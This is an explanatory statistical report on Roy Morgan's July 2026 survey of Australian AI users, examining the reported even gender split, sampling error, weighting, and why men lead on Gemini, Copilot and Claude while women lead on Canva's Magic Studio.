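# The gender split among Australian AI users in Roy Morgan's July 2026 research

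## What did Roy Morgan measure, and how?

The Australian research company Roy Morgan reported in *AI usage shows an even gender split* (2026), a press release of 14 July, that men make up 50.3% of the country's AI users (6.8 million people) and women 49.7% (6.7 million). Men and women use ChatGPT in about equal numbers, while Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Claude have more male users and Canva's Magic Studio has more female users.

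These five AI platforms, meaning named products that people use directly, are all generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is a chatbot that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Gemini, Copilot and Claude are rival assistants from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Magic Studio, from the Australian company Canva, is a set of design tools that make images, videos or text from a user's description.

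Roy Morgan is named after its founder. The Department of Finance's *Roy Morgan Research Ltd*, a company profile on an Australian government site, dates the firm to 1941. By its own account, the company did public opinion polling and consumer research, and later began collecting readership figures for publishers and agencies. It still does political polling, and on the day it released the AI research, it also mentioned the gender split at the end of a weekly update on federal voting intention, consumer confidence and unemployment (Roy Morgan, 2026).

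Roy Morgan sells its consumer data to businesses, and the July release seems written for them. Much of it covers jobs and money. Among AI users, 51% work full time, compared with just over 40% of all Australians. Their median personal income is $67,000 a year, compared with $53,000 for everyone aged 14 and over, and their median savings and investments are $181,000, compared with $149,000. Michele Levine, the chief executive, calls AI users "a valuable demographic for advertisers to reach".

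This helps explain the form of the gender figures, though it doesn't make them wrong. Advertisers want to know who is in an audience, and the release describes the audience of each platform. It does not give the percentage of all women who use AI, which readers would need to judge whether women have taken it up as readily as men.

### The survey behind the figures

The figures come from Single Source, a national survey that Roy Morgan runs all year. Roy Morgan's *Single Source*, the company's description of the survey, lists subjects including lifestyle and attitudes, media habits, brands, shopping, finances and leisure. Roy Morgan designed the survey to collect all this information from the same people, so a release about chatbots can also report their users' median savings.

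Roy Morgan (2024) announced the current design, which started in January 2025. Each month the company aims for about 2,000 interviews face to face, about 2,000 by telephone and about 1,000 online. For the face-to-face interviews, it picks addresses at random across the country and sends interviewers to them. Tourism Research Australia, the government body that gets its domestic travel statistics from these interviews, tells householders that most interviews take about 30 minutes in person and 11 minutes online, and that some questions are unrelated to travel. Interviewers can still visit homes with a "do not knock" sticker because the rule behind it covers selling, not research.

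After the interview, Roy Morgan uses a second questionnaire, the self-completion journal, which people fill in by themselves. It recruits most journal respondents from people it has already interviewed. Roy Morgan does not specify in its July release whether the AI question was part of the interview or the journal. The question's base of 14,646 people is close to the 15,000 interviews that the design should produce in three months, which suggests, but does not confirm, that it was part of the interview.

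Finally, the company weights the answers. No survey reaches every group in its true proportion, so Roy Morgan compares its sample with official population figures and adjusts how much each answer counts. If young men are scarcer in the sample than in the country, each young man's answers count for a little more. A 2017 note on the *Single Source* page describes how Roy Morgan applies Australian Bureau of Statistics population estimates, and it reports changes by area, age group and sex, though the company may have altered the details since then. Weighting also turns percentages into headcounts. If 13.6 million users are 58% of the population aged 14 and over, that population is roughly 23.4 million, so each of the 14,646 respondents represents about 1,600 Australians on average.

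If the weights bring the sample into line with the official numbers of men and women, as the 2017 note suggests, the survey takes those numbers as given and estimates the fraction of each group that uses AI.

Roy Morgan's Single Source survey is large by the standards of consumer research. *Magazines matter to a clear majority of Australians* (2026) gives its sample as 64,960 for the 12 months to December 2025. How people are selected matters more than the size of the sample, however. Roy Morgan criticises its competitors on this point, arguing that most ongoing consumer surveys rely on commercial online panels, whose members have volunteered in return for points and rewards. When researchers choose addresses at random, people who would never join a panel can still be selected.

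That argument is a good one, particularly for a survey of AI use, though the company has an obvious interest in making it. People who join online panels are already online and comfortable filling in forms there, so they probably use AI more than their neighbours do. A survey that recruits only from panels could therefore overstate AI use, especially among older people. Weighting by age would not necessarily correct this, because the 70-year-olds on the panel may not be typical of people their age.

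The announcement describes random address selection only for the face-to-face interviews, which are about two fifths of the total. It does not explain how Roy Morgan finds the people it interviews online, and it says that journal respondents come "predominantly", so not entirely, from interviews with a random sample.

The second is more serious, because random selection determines whom the interviewer approaches but not whether they answer. Tourism Research Australia's *Changes to the Australian resident tourism statistics collection in 2025* attributes a growing reluctance to take part in telephone interviews to scam calls, data breaches and changing habits. It gives this reluctance as a reason for abandoning the agency's old telephone survey. Single Source still includes about 2,000 telephone interviews a month.

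Even careful surveys can have very high refusal rates. The Social Research Centre's *Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods* (2024) reports outcome rates for Life in Australia, a separate panel with random recruitment. Only 11.3% of the people approached agreed to join. The cumulative response rate fell to 5.6% after others failed to complete a profile, left the panel or didn't answer the survey. Roy Morgan's rate is probably higher, because joining a panel takes more commitment than a single interview, and the company maintains that interviews at the door get the best response of any method. But neither of its AI releases gives a response rate.

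If people who distrust strangers at the door also tend to distrust AI, the survey would miss too many non-users and the 58% figure would be too high. Weighting by age, sex and area would not reveal the problem, because the missing people would differ from the rest in attitude, not in those characteristics. The comparison between men and women is somewhat safer than the total, because the split would still be correct if the survey overstated use by the same proportion for both sexes. It would be wrong only if non-response affected men and women differently, for instance if women who refused were much less likely to use AI than women who agreed, and the same was not true of men. Roy Morgan has published no evidence either way.

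Mixing interview methods creates a smaller problem. An interviewer at the door can show people a card listing products, which Roy Morgan counts among the advantages of visiting in person. People interviewed by telephone have no card to look at, so they may well remember using ChatGPT but forget a less famous tool they tried three weeks ago.

### Who counts as an AI user

The July release reported on the 14,646 people aged 14 and over whom Roy Morgan interviewed from January to March 2026. The company had already published the main results from the same interviews on 2 June, in *13.6 million Australians now use AI tools* (2026). The gender split therefore describes the first quarter of the year, and was more than three months old when it came out. That delay is meaningful in a market that Levine describes as "still growing rapidly".

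Roy Morgan counts a person as an AI user if they are aged 14 or over and used at least one AI tool in an average four weeks. The releases do not define "average", but since the interviews run every week, it probably means that each person reports on a recent four-week period and the company averages the results over the quarter. A person who asked ChatGPT for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who uses Claude all day.

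According to the June release, the Gemini figure covers only active use, which means deliberately opening the tool. It excludes the embedded use that comes with a Google search, so someone who only reads an AI-written answer above the search results is not counted as a Gemini user. Without that rule, the count would presumably include a large part of everyone who searches with Google, many of whom would not think of themselves as using AI. The releases state no matching rule for Copilot, which Microsoft builds into its office software, or for Magic Studio, which is part of a wider design service, so respondents may have to decide for themselves what counts as using them.

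On this definition, Roy Morgan found 13.6 million AI users, or 58% of Australians aged 14 and over. (The separate counts for men and women add up to 13.5 million because of rounding.) ChatGPT had 10.5 million users, Gemini 5 million, Copilot 4 million, Magic Studio 1.4 million and Claude 777,000. These figures add up to more than 21 million, so many people must use two or more platforms. Adding up the men and women on each platform would therefore count some people more than once.

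Age makes a large difference, as the percentages that Roy Morgan published in June show:

| Age group | Any AI tool | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–17 | 66% | 59% | 27% | 13% |
| 18–24 | 68% | 58% | 23% | 11% |
| 25–34 | 74% | 62% | 25% | 21% |
| 35–49 | 72% | 59% | 27% | 24% |
| 50–64 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| 65 and over | 31% | 16% | 13% | 10% |
| All aged 14 and over | 58% | 45% | 21% | 17% |

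AI use peaks among people aged 25 to 34 and drops by 22 percentage points between the 35–49 group and the 50–64 group. People aged 50 to 64 are more likely than people aged 18 to 24 to use Copilot, but not ChatGPT or Gemini.

Each number in the table is a usage rate, the percentage of everyone in a group who uses AI or a given platform. The gender figures in the July release are shares of users, the percentage of users who are men or women. Unlike a usage rate, a share depends on how many men and women are in the group to begin with. For example, if half of the women and half of the men use AI in a workplace with 60 women and 40 men, there are 30 female users and 20 male users. Women make up 60% of users, even though the usage rate is 50% for both women and men. Because Roy Morgan published usage rates by age and shares of users by gender, the figures in the two releases are not directly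 comparable.

### What the releases leave out

Neither release prints the question that interviewers asked. The wording matters because "Have you used any of these AI tools?" with a list of names could get different answers from "Do you use AI?". It is also unclear whether the total of 13.6 million includes users of platforms outside the top five, such as Grok or Meta AI. The June release says usage has "taken off" over the last few years but gives no earlier figure, so the two releases don't show whether women have been catching up with men or were level from the start.

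They also don't cover what people use AI for or how often. Frequency probably matters more for comparing men and women, because a single count can combine daily and occasional users. Telsyte's *Four in five AI users now engage monthly* (2026), from an Australian firm of technology analysts, reports 17.4 million AI users, or 77% of people aged 16 and over. Of these, 14.3 million use AI at least monthly, and just over a third of those monthly users (5.2 million) use it every day. The monthly figure is the closest match to Roy Morgan's four-week measure, and the two are similar even though Telsyte leaves out 14- and 15-year-olds. If men made up most of the daily users and women most of the occasional ones, a four-week count could still show an even split.

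Roy Morgan does not break the gender split down by age or job. The total could be even if more men used AI among older people and more women did among younger ones, or if gaps within particular occupations cancelled out. The July release gives figures for students and full-time workers, but only for both sexes combined.

Roy Morgan appears to have published no newer count of AI users between July and early December 2026. Xinhua's *Over 13 mln Australians use AI in daily lives* (2026), a story of 20 October from the Chinese state news agency, reports that 13.6 million Australians use AI tools every day, including 74% of people aged 25 to 34 and 72% of those aged 35 to 49. It attributes the estimate to the federal agency Jobs and Skills Australia, but all three numbers are identical to Roy Morgan's from June, so this is almost certainly not a new count. The likeliest explanation is that "at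 least once in four weeks" became "every day" somewhere between the survey and the news story. On Telsyte's figures, that change would overstate the number of daily users by more than eight million.

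## How even is the split once population and sampling error are counted?

Roy Morgan's estimates of the number of male and female AI users are too close for a survey of this size to find a difference. Because Australia has more women than men in the age range the survey covers, near-equal numbers of users mean that men are probably a little more likely to use AI, by two or three percentage points.

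### Is 50.3% different from half?

The published headcounts are rounded, so the 6.8 million men and 6.7 million women add up to slightly less than the 13.6 million total. If the exact total is 13.56 million, for example, there are 6.82 million male users and 6.74 million female users. Men then lead by about 80,000 people, rather than the 100,000 difference between the rounded counts.

That lead comes from a sample, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different figure. The margin of error describes how far an estimate is likely to be from the true figure because of sampling alone. According to *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a guide from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, a pollster who ran the same survey 100 times could expect 95 of the results to fall within the margin of the true figure.

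The size of the margin depends mainly on how many people are behind the estimate. Roy Morgan interviewed 14,646 people, but the 50.3% describes only the AI users among them. Since 58% of the sample used AI, that is about 8,500 people. (Weighting means the actual number may be a little different.) For a simple random sample, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of people)

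The square root gives the typical size of a chance error, and multiplying it by 1.96 widens it to cover 95% of cases. With a share of 0.503 and 8,500 people, the typical error is 0.0054, or about half a percentage point, so the margin is about 1.1 points. This agrees with the table of margins Roy Morgan prints under its releases, which lists ±1.1 points for a sample of 7,500 and ±1.0 for 10,000.

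The true share of men among AI users probably lies between 49.2% and 51.4%, and an even split is well within that range. In the sample of 8,500, men outnumbered women by about 50. Even if Australia had equal numbers of male and female users, a sample of this size would put one sex or the other at 50.3% or higher more than half the time. To distinguish 50.3% from 50%, Roy Morgan would need about 107,000 AI users in its sample, which would take a little over three years of interviews at the current pace.

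The gap between men's 50.3% and women's 49.7% is 0.6 points, twice the 0.3 points by which men's share exceeds half, but its margin of error is also twice as large. As Pew Research Center explains for election candidates, if chance has made one side's share too high, it has probably made the other side's too low.

### From shares of users to usage rates

Equal numbers of male and female users would mean equal uptake only if the population were also evenly split. *Australia Civilian Population*, a republication of official figures by the data company CEIC, lists 22,957,386 civilians aged 15 and over in December 2025, of whom 11,664,939 (50.8%) were women.

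To see what this does to the comparison, imagine 1,000 typical Australians from that population, 492 of them men and 508 women. If 58% use AI, there are 580 users. Men make up 50.3% of the users, which is 292 people, and women make up the other 288. The usage rates are then:

- men: 292 ÷ 492 = 59.3%
- women: 288 ÷ 508 = 56.7%

The gender gap is about 2.6 percentage points. These rates are calculations from published figures, not Roy Morgan results.

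The gap between men's and women's usage rates depends somewhat on the population figures used. Roy Morgan's own benchmark for people aged 14 and over, from November 2017, was 9,954,000 men and 10,300,900 women. It is old, but it matches the survey's age range, and it gives rates of 59.4% for men and 56.7% for women, a gap of 2.7 points. The newer civilian figures leave out 14-year-olds and members of the defence force. Both groups contain more males than females, so including them would probably reduce the gap by about 0.2 points.

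Australia's overall sex ratio includes young children, whom Roy Morgan does not interview and among whom boys outnumber girls, so it does not match the surveyed population. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Regional population by age and sex* (2026) gives that ratio as 98.6 males for every 100 females in June 2025. Using it would bring the gap down to about 1.5 points.

If women used AI at the men's rate, which is 2.6 points higher, Australia would have roughly 300,000 more female users. That gap is small compared with the 41-point gap Roy Morgan found between people aged 35 to 49 and those aged 65 and over.

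Age also explains part of the gender gap. Women live longer, and the civilian figures show 331,000 more women than men aged 65 and over, nearly nine tenths of the surplus of women in the population aged 15 and over. Only 31% of people aged 65 and over use AI, so these extra women lower the overall rate for women even if women are as likely to use it as men of the same age.

A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. About 22.5% of women aged 15 and over are at least 65, compared with 20.3% of men. For overall use to be 58%, about 65% of people under 65 must use AI. If men and women used it at the same rate within each age group, men would still lead by about three quarters of a point overall. That leaves about 1.8 points of the gap for other explanations.

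### Could chance explain the gap in rates?

If the sample resembles the population, it probably contains about 7,200 men and 7,440 women. For a simple random sample, each group's usage rate then has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. The difference between the rates has a larger margin, 1.6 points, because either rate could be wrong. This figure is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Simply adding the margins would overstate the error, because the men and women are separate groups and chance will rarely make one rate much too high and the other much too low in the same survey.

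The 2.6-point gap is bigger than that. On this calculation, the true gap is probably between 1 and 4 points in men's favour.

The same interviews show no clear lead for men in the number of users but a probable lead in usage rates, mostly because the two comparisons have different baselines. If men and women were equally likely to use AI, men would make up 49.2% of users, not 50%, and 50.3% is further from 49.2% than from 50%. The comparison of rates is also more precise because it takes the number of men and women in the country as known from official statistics. If Roy Morgan's weighting does the same, the margin of error on men's share of users falls from 1.1 points to about 0.7, which is still too large to distinguish 50.3% from an even split.

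All of these margins assume a simple random sample, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Sample Design* defines as one where every possible sample of a given size has the same chance of selection. Single Source, which combines face-to-face, telephone and online interviews and then weights the answers, is not a simple random sample.

Weighting makes a survey more representative but less precise. Suppose a pollster interviews 100 people, then counts 50 of them as 1.5 people each and the other 50 as 0.5 each. The total is still 100, but the result depends more on the first 50 people's answers, so it is only as precise as an unweighted sample of 80. The design effect is 100 ÷ 80, or 1.25. To account for the lost precision, the pollster multiplies the unweighted margin of error by the square root of the design effect.

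A design effect of about 2.6 would widen the margin of error from 1.6 points to 2.6, equal to the gap. The 2017 population figures give a slightly larger gap, so the design effect would have to be about 2.8. Below those values, the gap is larger than the margin.

Roy Morgan advises readers to allow for design effects "as appropriate" but does not say how large they are. Other Australian surveys give some idea. The Social Research Centre study behind the response rates discussed earlier used much the same questionnaire with eight separate samples. *Results from the 2022 Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods (ACSSM)* (Pennay, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) reports how much precision each sample lost through weighting. The last column of this table shows the margin on Roy Morgan's gender gap if Single Source had the same design effect as each sample.

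| Type of sample | Precision kept after weighting | Design effect | Margin on the gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, no weighting | 100% | 1.0 | ±1.6 points |
| Best of four commercial online panels | 81% | 1.2 | ±1.8 points |
| Telephone survey, random mobile numbers | 74% | 1.4 | ±1.9 points |
| Life in Australia, randomly recruited panel | 59% | 1.7 | ±2.1 points |
| Video interviews with members of that panel | 40% | 2.5 | ±2.5 points |

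A gap of 2.6 points exceeds every margin in the table, though it only just exceeds the one in the last row. Single Source's margin is probably nearer the middle of the table. Pennay and colleagues weighted their samples by education, household size and language as well as age, gender and area, and more adjustments usually reduce precision further. If Roy Morgan still weights mainly by area, age and sex, it should lose less precision.

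The table covers only weighting. Face-to-face surveys often lose further precision because interviewers visit several homes in one neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to be alike. This matters less for the gender split than for the 58% total, because most neighbourhoods have about as many women as men, so an area full of AI enthusiasts raises the rates for both.

Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between men and women. The evidence for a gap between men and women of the same age is much weaker. Without the effect of women's longer lives, the gap is 1.8 points, which would be within the margin of error with a design effect of only 1.3, lower than the telephone survey's. The figures are still evidence against a large gap, because even with the widest margin in the table, men's lead would be no more than about 5 points.

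### Errors that no margin covers

A margin of error accounts only for chance in who ends up in the sample, not for people who refuse to take part, wrong answers, or questions that respondents understand differently.

These other errors are large in election polling. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 American general-election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone. Morris concludes that the real uncertainty is about double what pollsters report. Some of the extra uncertainty comes from problems that a survey of AI use doesn't have, such as voters who decide late and guesses about who will turn out.

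Pennay and colleagues found something similar for ordinary social questions. They checked their eight samples against reliable outside figures on subjects such as income, smoking and health. After weighting, the average error ranged from 4.5 to 6.7 points across the samples, so even the lowest average error was larger than the gender gap in AI use.

Errors that affect men and women alike largely cancel out in the comparison, but a small error that affects only one sex could create a gap of this size.

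Take non-response. Suppose that men and women really use AI at the same rate, 56.7%. Suppose too that men who use AI are slightly more willing to be interviewed than men who don't, so that 11.1% of them agree compared with 10% of the others, while AI use makes no difference to women's willingness. The survey would then find that about 59.3% of men use AI, which is the whole of the apparent gap. The opposite pattern would hide a real gap about twice as large. (The 10% is only an example.)

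Memory errors could also produce a gap. The question covers four weeks, and people can forget a single request to a chatbot or think that something from two months ago was more recent. If one in 23 female users wrongly answered no and male users made no such mistake, the gap would be 2.6 points. There is no particular reason to think that women forget more, but Roy Morgan relies on what people report, so it has no check on this.

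Respondents may also disagree about what counts as AI. Differing definitions are probably one reason Australian surveys report such different totals. Roy Morgan puts AI use at 58% and Telsyte puts it at 77%. *Many Australians are using AI but attitudes towards the technology vary*, published in the Australian National University's ANU Reporter, puts generative AI use at 48.6%, based on a survey of more than 3,500 adults. Estimates differ even for a single product, with Telsyte reporting 13.8 million ChatGPT users and Roy Morgan 10.5 million.

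Timing may account for some of this. *Australians turn to AI as trust gap widens, study finds* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Telsyte's count of AI users grew by more than 6 million in a year. If both sexes were taking up AI at that pace, women would reach the men's current rate in a little over a month.

The definition affects the gender comparison most where AI is part of a larger product. Someone who removes the background from a photo in Canva may not think of that as using AI, and most of the people who told Roy Morgan they use Canva's AI tools are women. If many others use those tools without recognising them as AI, and use no other AI, the survey has missed more women than men. Counting about 300,000 overlooked women would close the gap.

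## Which platforms do men and women use, and why do they differ?

Men's lead on Gemini, Copilot and Claude, and women's lead on Canva's Magic Studio, are too large to be due to chance. More men than women work full-time, which probably accounts for about half of men's lead on Copilot and Claude. It accounts for much less of their lead on Gemini, and it can't explain the female majority on Magic Studio.

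### Users of each platform

Roy Morgan published the number of men and women who use each of the five platforms, and the other columns in this table are calculated from those counts. The respondent numbers assume that each respondent represents about 1,600 Australians, and the margins of error assume a simple random sample.

| Platform | Women | Men | Men's share of users | Respondents (approx.) | Margin of error |
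|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.3 million | just under 5.2 million | 49.4% | 6,600 | ±1.2 points |
| Gemini | 2.1 million | 2.8 million | 57.1% | 3,100 | ±1.7 points |
| Copilot | 1.7 million | 2.3 million | 57.5% | 2,500 | ±1.9 points |
| Magic Studio | 821,000 | 547,000 | 40.0% | 860 | ±3.3 points |
| Claude | 318,000 | 459,000 | 59.1% | 490 | ±4.4 points |

Men's share of Claude users is based on only about 490 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 63%, all of which is above half. With a design effect of 2.5, the largest among the Australian samples discussed earlier, the margin of error would be about 7 points, which is still smaller than the 9 points by which Claude's male share exceeds half. For Gemini, Copilot and Magic Studio, the gap from half is larger relative to the margin of error.

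Men make up 49.4% of ChatGPT's users, which is within the margin of error of an even split. That is almost the same as their 49.2% share of the population, so about 45% of each sex uses ChatGPT.

The survey is too small to rank the three platforms that have more male than female users. Claude's male share is 1.6 points higher than Copilot's, but with so few Claude users, that difference could easily be due to chance. Roy Morgan also rounds the Gemini and Copilot counts to the nearest 100,000, so the male share of either could be about a point higher or lower than the table suggests.

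### How men can lead on three platforms but not overall

Adding up the male users of all five platforms gives 11.3 million. Australia has 6.8 million male AI users, so each uses about 1.7 of these platforms on average. For women, the sum is 10.2 million across 6.7 million users, or about 1.5 each.

Suppose ten men and ten women use AI, and eight of each use ChatGPT. If three of those men and one of the women also start using Gemini, Gemini gains three times as many male users as female users. There are still ten male and ten female AI users, because all four people already used AI.

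Many Australians must use both ChatGPT and Gemini. About 1.6 million male AI users don't use ChatGPT, but Gemini has 2.8 million male users, so at least 1.2 million men use both. The same subtraction gives at least 700,000 women. The real overlap is probably much larger.

The same average could result from many men using two platforms or a few men using all of them. Telsyte reports that more than one in five Australian AI users have five or more services, but it does not split that figure by gender.

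The average also depends on which platforms are counted. Meta AI, the assistant from the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is not in Roy Morgan's top five, but Telsyte ranks it third in Australia with 5.6 million users, just ahead of Copilot. If its Australian users are split fairly evenly between men and women, as its US users are, counting them would narrow men's lead in platforms per person. Counting Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would probably widen it again.

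### The same pattern in the United States

American men and women differ in much the same way. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, during the same quarter as the Australian interviews. This table compares its results with Australian usage rates calculated from the published user counts and the population figures in the previous section.

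| Platform | Australian men | Australian women | American men | American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45% | 45% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% | 18% | 29% | 20% |
| Copilot | 20% | 14% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude | 4% | 3% | 9% | 4% |

Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they ever use each chatbot, while Roy Morgan measured use in a four-week period, so the levels are not strictly comparable. The pattern is still very similar. Pew also found that 11% of men and 4% of women use Grok, while 13% of men and 15% of women use Meta AI. It did not ask about Canva.

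S&P Global (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier American survey. Men's share of ChatGPT users had fallen from 56% to 50% in a year, while Copilot and Gemini users remained heavily male and Meta AI's were close to evenly split. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) likewise found that, among people who used Claude as their main assistant, the proportion of men was higher than for any other major platform.

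So the explanation is unlikely to be something specific to Australia, such as a local marketing campaign or the wording of Roy Morgan's question.

One set of American data contradicts this. *Comscore's New AI Intelligence Report Shows Massive Growth for Claude* (TV Technology, 2026) gives figures from Comscore, which measures online audiences with a panel. On Comscore's index of mobile use in March 2026, women scored 113 for ChatGPT, 118 for Gemini and 123 for Copilot, while men scored 87, 82 and 77. An index like this usually sets the average at 100, so women seem to have been ahead of men on all three.

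Comscore's figures cover only mobile devices, and men may do more of their AI work on computers. That could explain why the Copilot figures differ, if most people use it at a desk, but it is a less convincing explanation for Gemini. The index may also measure something other than the number of users, such as the amount of use. Roy Morgan and Pew Research Center both counted people on any device and got similar results in two countries, so they seem the better guide to who uses each platform. But both relied on what people remembered, so Comscore's figures are a reason to treat their results with some caution.

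### How much does full-time work explain?

Roy Morgan found that 63% of Copilot users and 65% of Claude users work full time, compared with 51% of all AI users and just over 40% of the population. They are also better off, with median incomes of $87,000 for Copilot users and $90,000 for Claude users, and median savings and investments of $281,000 and $240,000 respectively.

Most full-time workers are men. A platform that appeals to full-time workers will therefore have more male users, even if men and women in the same kind of job are equally keen on it.

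Official figures allow an estimate of the size of this effect. According to the Australian Government's *Status of Women Report Card 2025* (2025), women are 39.6% of full-time workers, so men hold 60.4% of full-time jobs. The bank ANZ (2026) reports that 43.2% of working women and 19.6% of working men were part time in January 2026. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Labour Force, Australia* (2026) shows that 67.4% of men and 60.2% of women had a job in May. Together, these more recent rates also give men between 60% and 61% of full-time jobs.

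Now take 1,000 typical Australians aged 14 and over, 492 of them men. About 400 of the 1,000 work full time, and 242 of those workers are men. That leaves 250 men among the other 600 people, or 41.7%. If employment were the only thing that mattered, men's share of Copilot users would be:

- from full-time workers: 63% × 60.4% = 38.1%
- from everyone else: 37% × 41.7% = 15.4%
- in total: 53.5%

The same calculation works for Claude and for AI users as a whole.

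| Users | Work full time | Men's share predicted from employment | Men's share observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 51% | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| Copilot | 63% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude | 65% | 53.9% | 59.1% |

If men and women were equally likely to use Copilot, men would be 49.2% of its users. Adjusting for employment raises that to 53.5%, about halfway to the observed figure. The adjustment closes a similar proportion of the gap for Claude.

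The 4 points left over for Copilot exceed its margin of error, even with a design effect of 2.5. Claude's 5.2 points exceed the simple margin of 4.4 points, but a design effect of 1.7 would widen that margin to almost 6, so employment and chance together could explain Claude's whole skew.

Employment differences alone would make men 51.2% of AI users, slightly more than the 50.3% Roy Morgan found. On this calculation, men's greater share of full-time jobs would put their usage rate almost 5 points above women's, but the actual gap is about 2.6 points. Women are therefore probably at least as likely to use AI as men with the same employment status. The evidence doesn't show that they are more likely to use it, because the difference between 51.2% and 50.3% is within the margin of error.

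The calculation treats everyone without a full-time job alike, even though that group includes retired people, school students and part-time office workers, and about two thirds of part-time workers are women. The predicted male share would drop to about 50% if all Copilot users without full-time jobs worked part time, and rise to about 54% if none of them had a job. The observed 57.5% is above both. Using the bureau's own count of full-time workers, about 44% of civilians aged 15 and over, would lower the predictions by roughly another half a point.

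Employment does not explain Magic Studio's gender split. Even if none of its users worked full time, the calculation would predict that 41.7% were men, slightly more than the observed 40%. Many of them clearly do work full time. Roy Morgan reports that Gemini's users have the lowest median income of the five platforms, at $63,000, so the median for Magic Studio's users must be at least that much, which is well above the national median. If half of them work full time, employment predicts that about 51% are men, which is 11 points too high.

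### Why jobs and income fail for Gemini

Gemini has nearly the same proportion of men as Copilot, but its users have much lower incomes. Roy Morgan does not publish the percentage of them who work full time, though it describes the figures for Copilot and Claude as significantly higher than those for other platforms. If 51% of Gemini's users work full time, the same as for AI users in general, employment would account for a male share of 51.2%, about 6 points below the actual 57.1%. For employment alone to explain the actual share, about 82% of Gemini's users would have to work full time, which is hard to believe when they have the lowest incomes of any platform's users.

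Income doesn't explain the difference any better. The Australian Government's *Status of Women Report Card 2026* (2026) puts the national gender pay gap at 11.5%. Men earn more on average, so a platform that appeals to high earners will tend to have more male users. But a platform with more male users will also tend to have a higher median income, whatever attracted them. Claude and Copilot fit either explanation. Gemini has many male users but not the high incomes, and Magic Studio's users, 60% of whom are women, earn at least as much as Gemini's.

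Gemini's users are older than ChatGPT's, which may be why their incomes are low. Roy Morgan's usage rates by age imply that about 13% of Gemini users are 65 or over, compared with 7% or 8% of ChatGPT users. Gemini's users also have more savings, as retired people often do. Students are a less likely reason, because they make up about 21% of Gemini's users, the same as for AI users overall, and 24% of ChatGPT's. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) also found that people who mainly used Gemini were older, with an average age of 42, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 33 for Claude. The proportion earning over $100,000 was 20 percentage points lower for Gemini than for Claude.

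Age makes the gender skew harder to explain. Women outnumber men among older Australians, so a platform with older users should have slightly fewer men.

Gemini could also have more male users if more men than women own Android phones, because Google puts Gemini on those phones. Telsyte lists it among the AI features built into Google's own Pixel models. Roy Morgan counts only people who open Gemini deliberately, but people are more likely to open an app that is already on their phone.

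Phone type may contribute to the difference in Gemini use, but it can't plausibly be the main reason, because the gap in phone ownership would have to be very large. Men are about 1.37 times as likely as women to use Gemini. If, for example, Android owners were twice as likely as iPhone owners to use it, and 40% of women had Android phones, about 92% of men would need to have them to produce that difference.

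Of the three platforms where men lead, Gemini is the hardest to explain. One possible reason is that men are keener to use AI to look things up, and Gemini belongs to Google, a search company. In Pew Research Center's American survey, 45% of men and 39% of women said they used chatbots to search for information. But that difference is smaller than the one for Gemini, and it is unclear why it would favour Gemini over ChatGPT, which answers the same questions and has no gender gap.

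### Computers, coding and occupations

Men are more likely than women to go online with a computer, at least in Britain. In June 2025, 49% of men and 38% of women online there used a PC or laptop, according to UKOM (2025), the body that oversees online audience measurement. Almost all men and women online used a smartphone, and women were more likely to use a tablet (28% compared with 23%).

This could matter for Copilot, since Microsoft builds it into Windows and its office software. If Australians are like Britons in this respect, and people used Copilot only on computers, men would make up 55–56% of its users. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this in Australia. The estimate can't simply be added to the one for employment, since many people use a computer because they have a full-time office job.

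Coding is a popular explanation for Claude's gender split, since most programmers are men and Claude's maker also sells a programming tool called Claude Code. Telsyte notes that people still favour computers over phones for demanding tasks such as coding, which would fit the British figures.

There is some evidence that men use AI more for programming than women do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Programming, finance and religion took up a larger share of men's conversations, and health, content creation and education a larger share of women's, when a computer grouped the conversations into themes. But when the researchers sorted the same material into OpenAI's own topic categories, none of the gender differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction is needed because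 comparing men and women on dozens of topics will produce a few differences by chance.

Women who write code may also use AI a little less than men who do. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), which covered scientists who program as part of their research, women reported using AI less often than men. The difference was statistically significant, though a broader test that included nonbinary scientists fell just short of significance. The scientists' choice of tools fits the coding explanation less well. Of 609 who named one, 64% chose ChatGPT and only 14% chose a dedicated programming tool such as GitHub Copilot or Claude Code. If programmers mostly use ChatGPT, coding should make ChatGPT's users more male as well.

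Coding could explain why Claude's Australian users skew male, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for Copilot's skew. By a rough calculation, if four in five programmers are men and Claude's other users are split as employment predicts, programmers would have to make up about a fifth of Claude's users to bring the male share up to 59.1%. That is about 155,000 people, which seems possible. For Copilot, programmers would have to number about 600,000, or one in every 17 full-time workers in the country. Some programmers may have told interviewers that they use Copilot when they meant GitHub Copilot, a separate coding product also owned by Microsoft, but this is speculation.

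The broader division of occupations may not explain the difference. The Australian Government reports that four in five people in Australia work in an occupation dominated by one sex, but women are more likely to hold the jobs that AI could affect most. Women's Agenda's *AI could unwind our women's workforce participation rate* summarises a report by the federal employment department, which sorted jobs into five groups by their exposure to AI. Men hold 43.7% of the jobs in the most exposed group and almost 70% of those in the least exposed.

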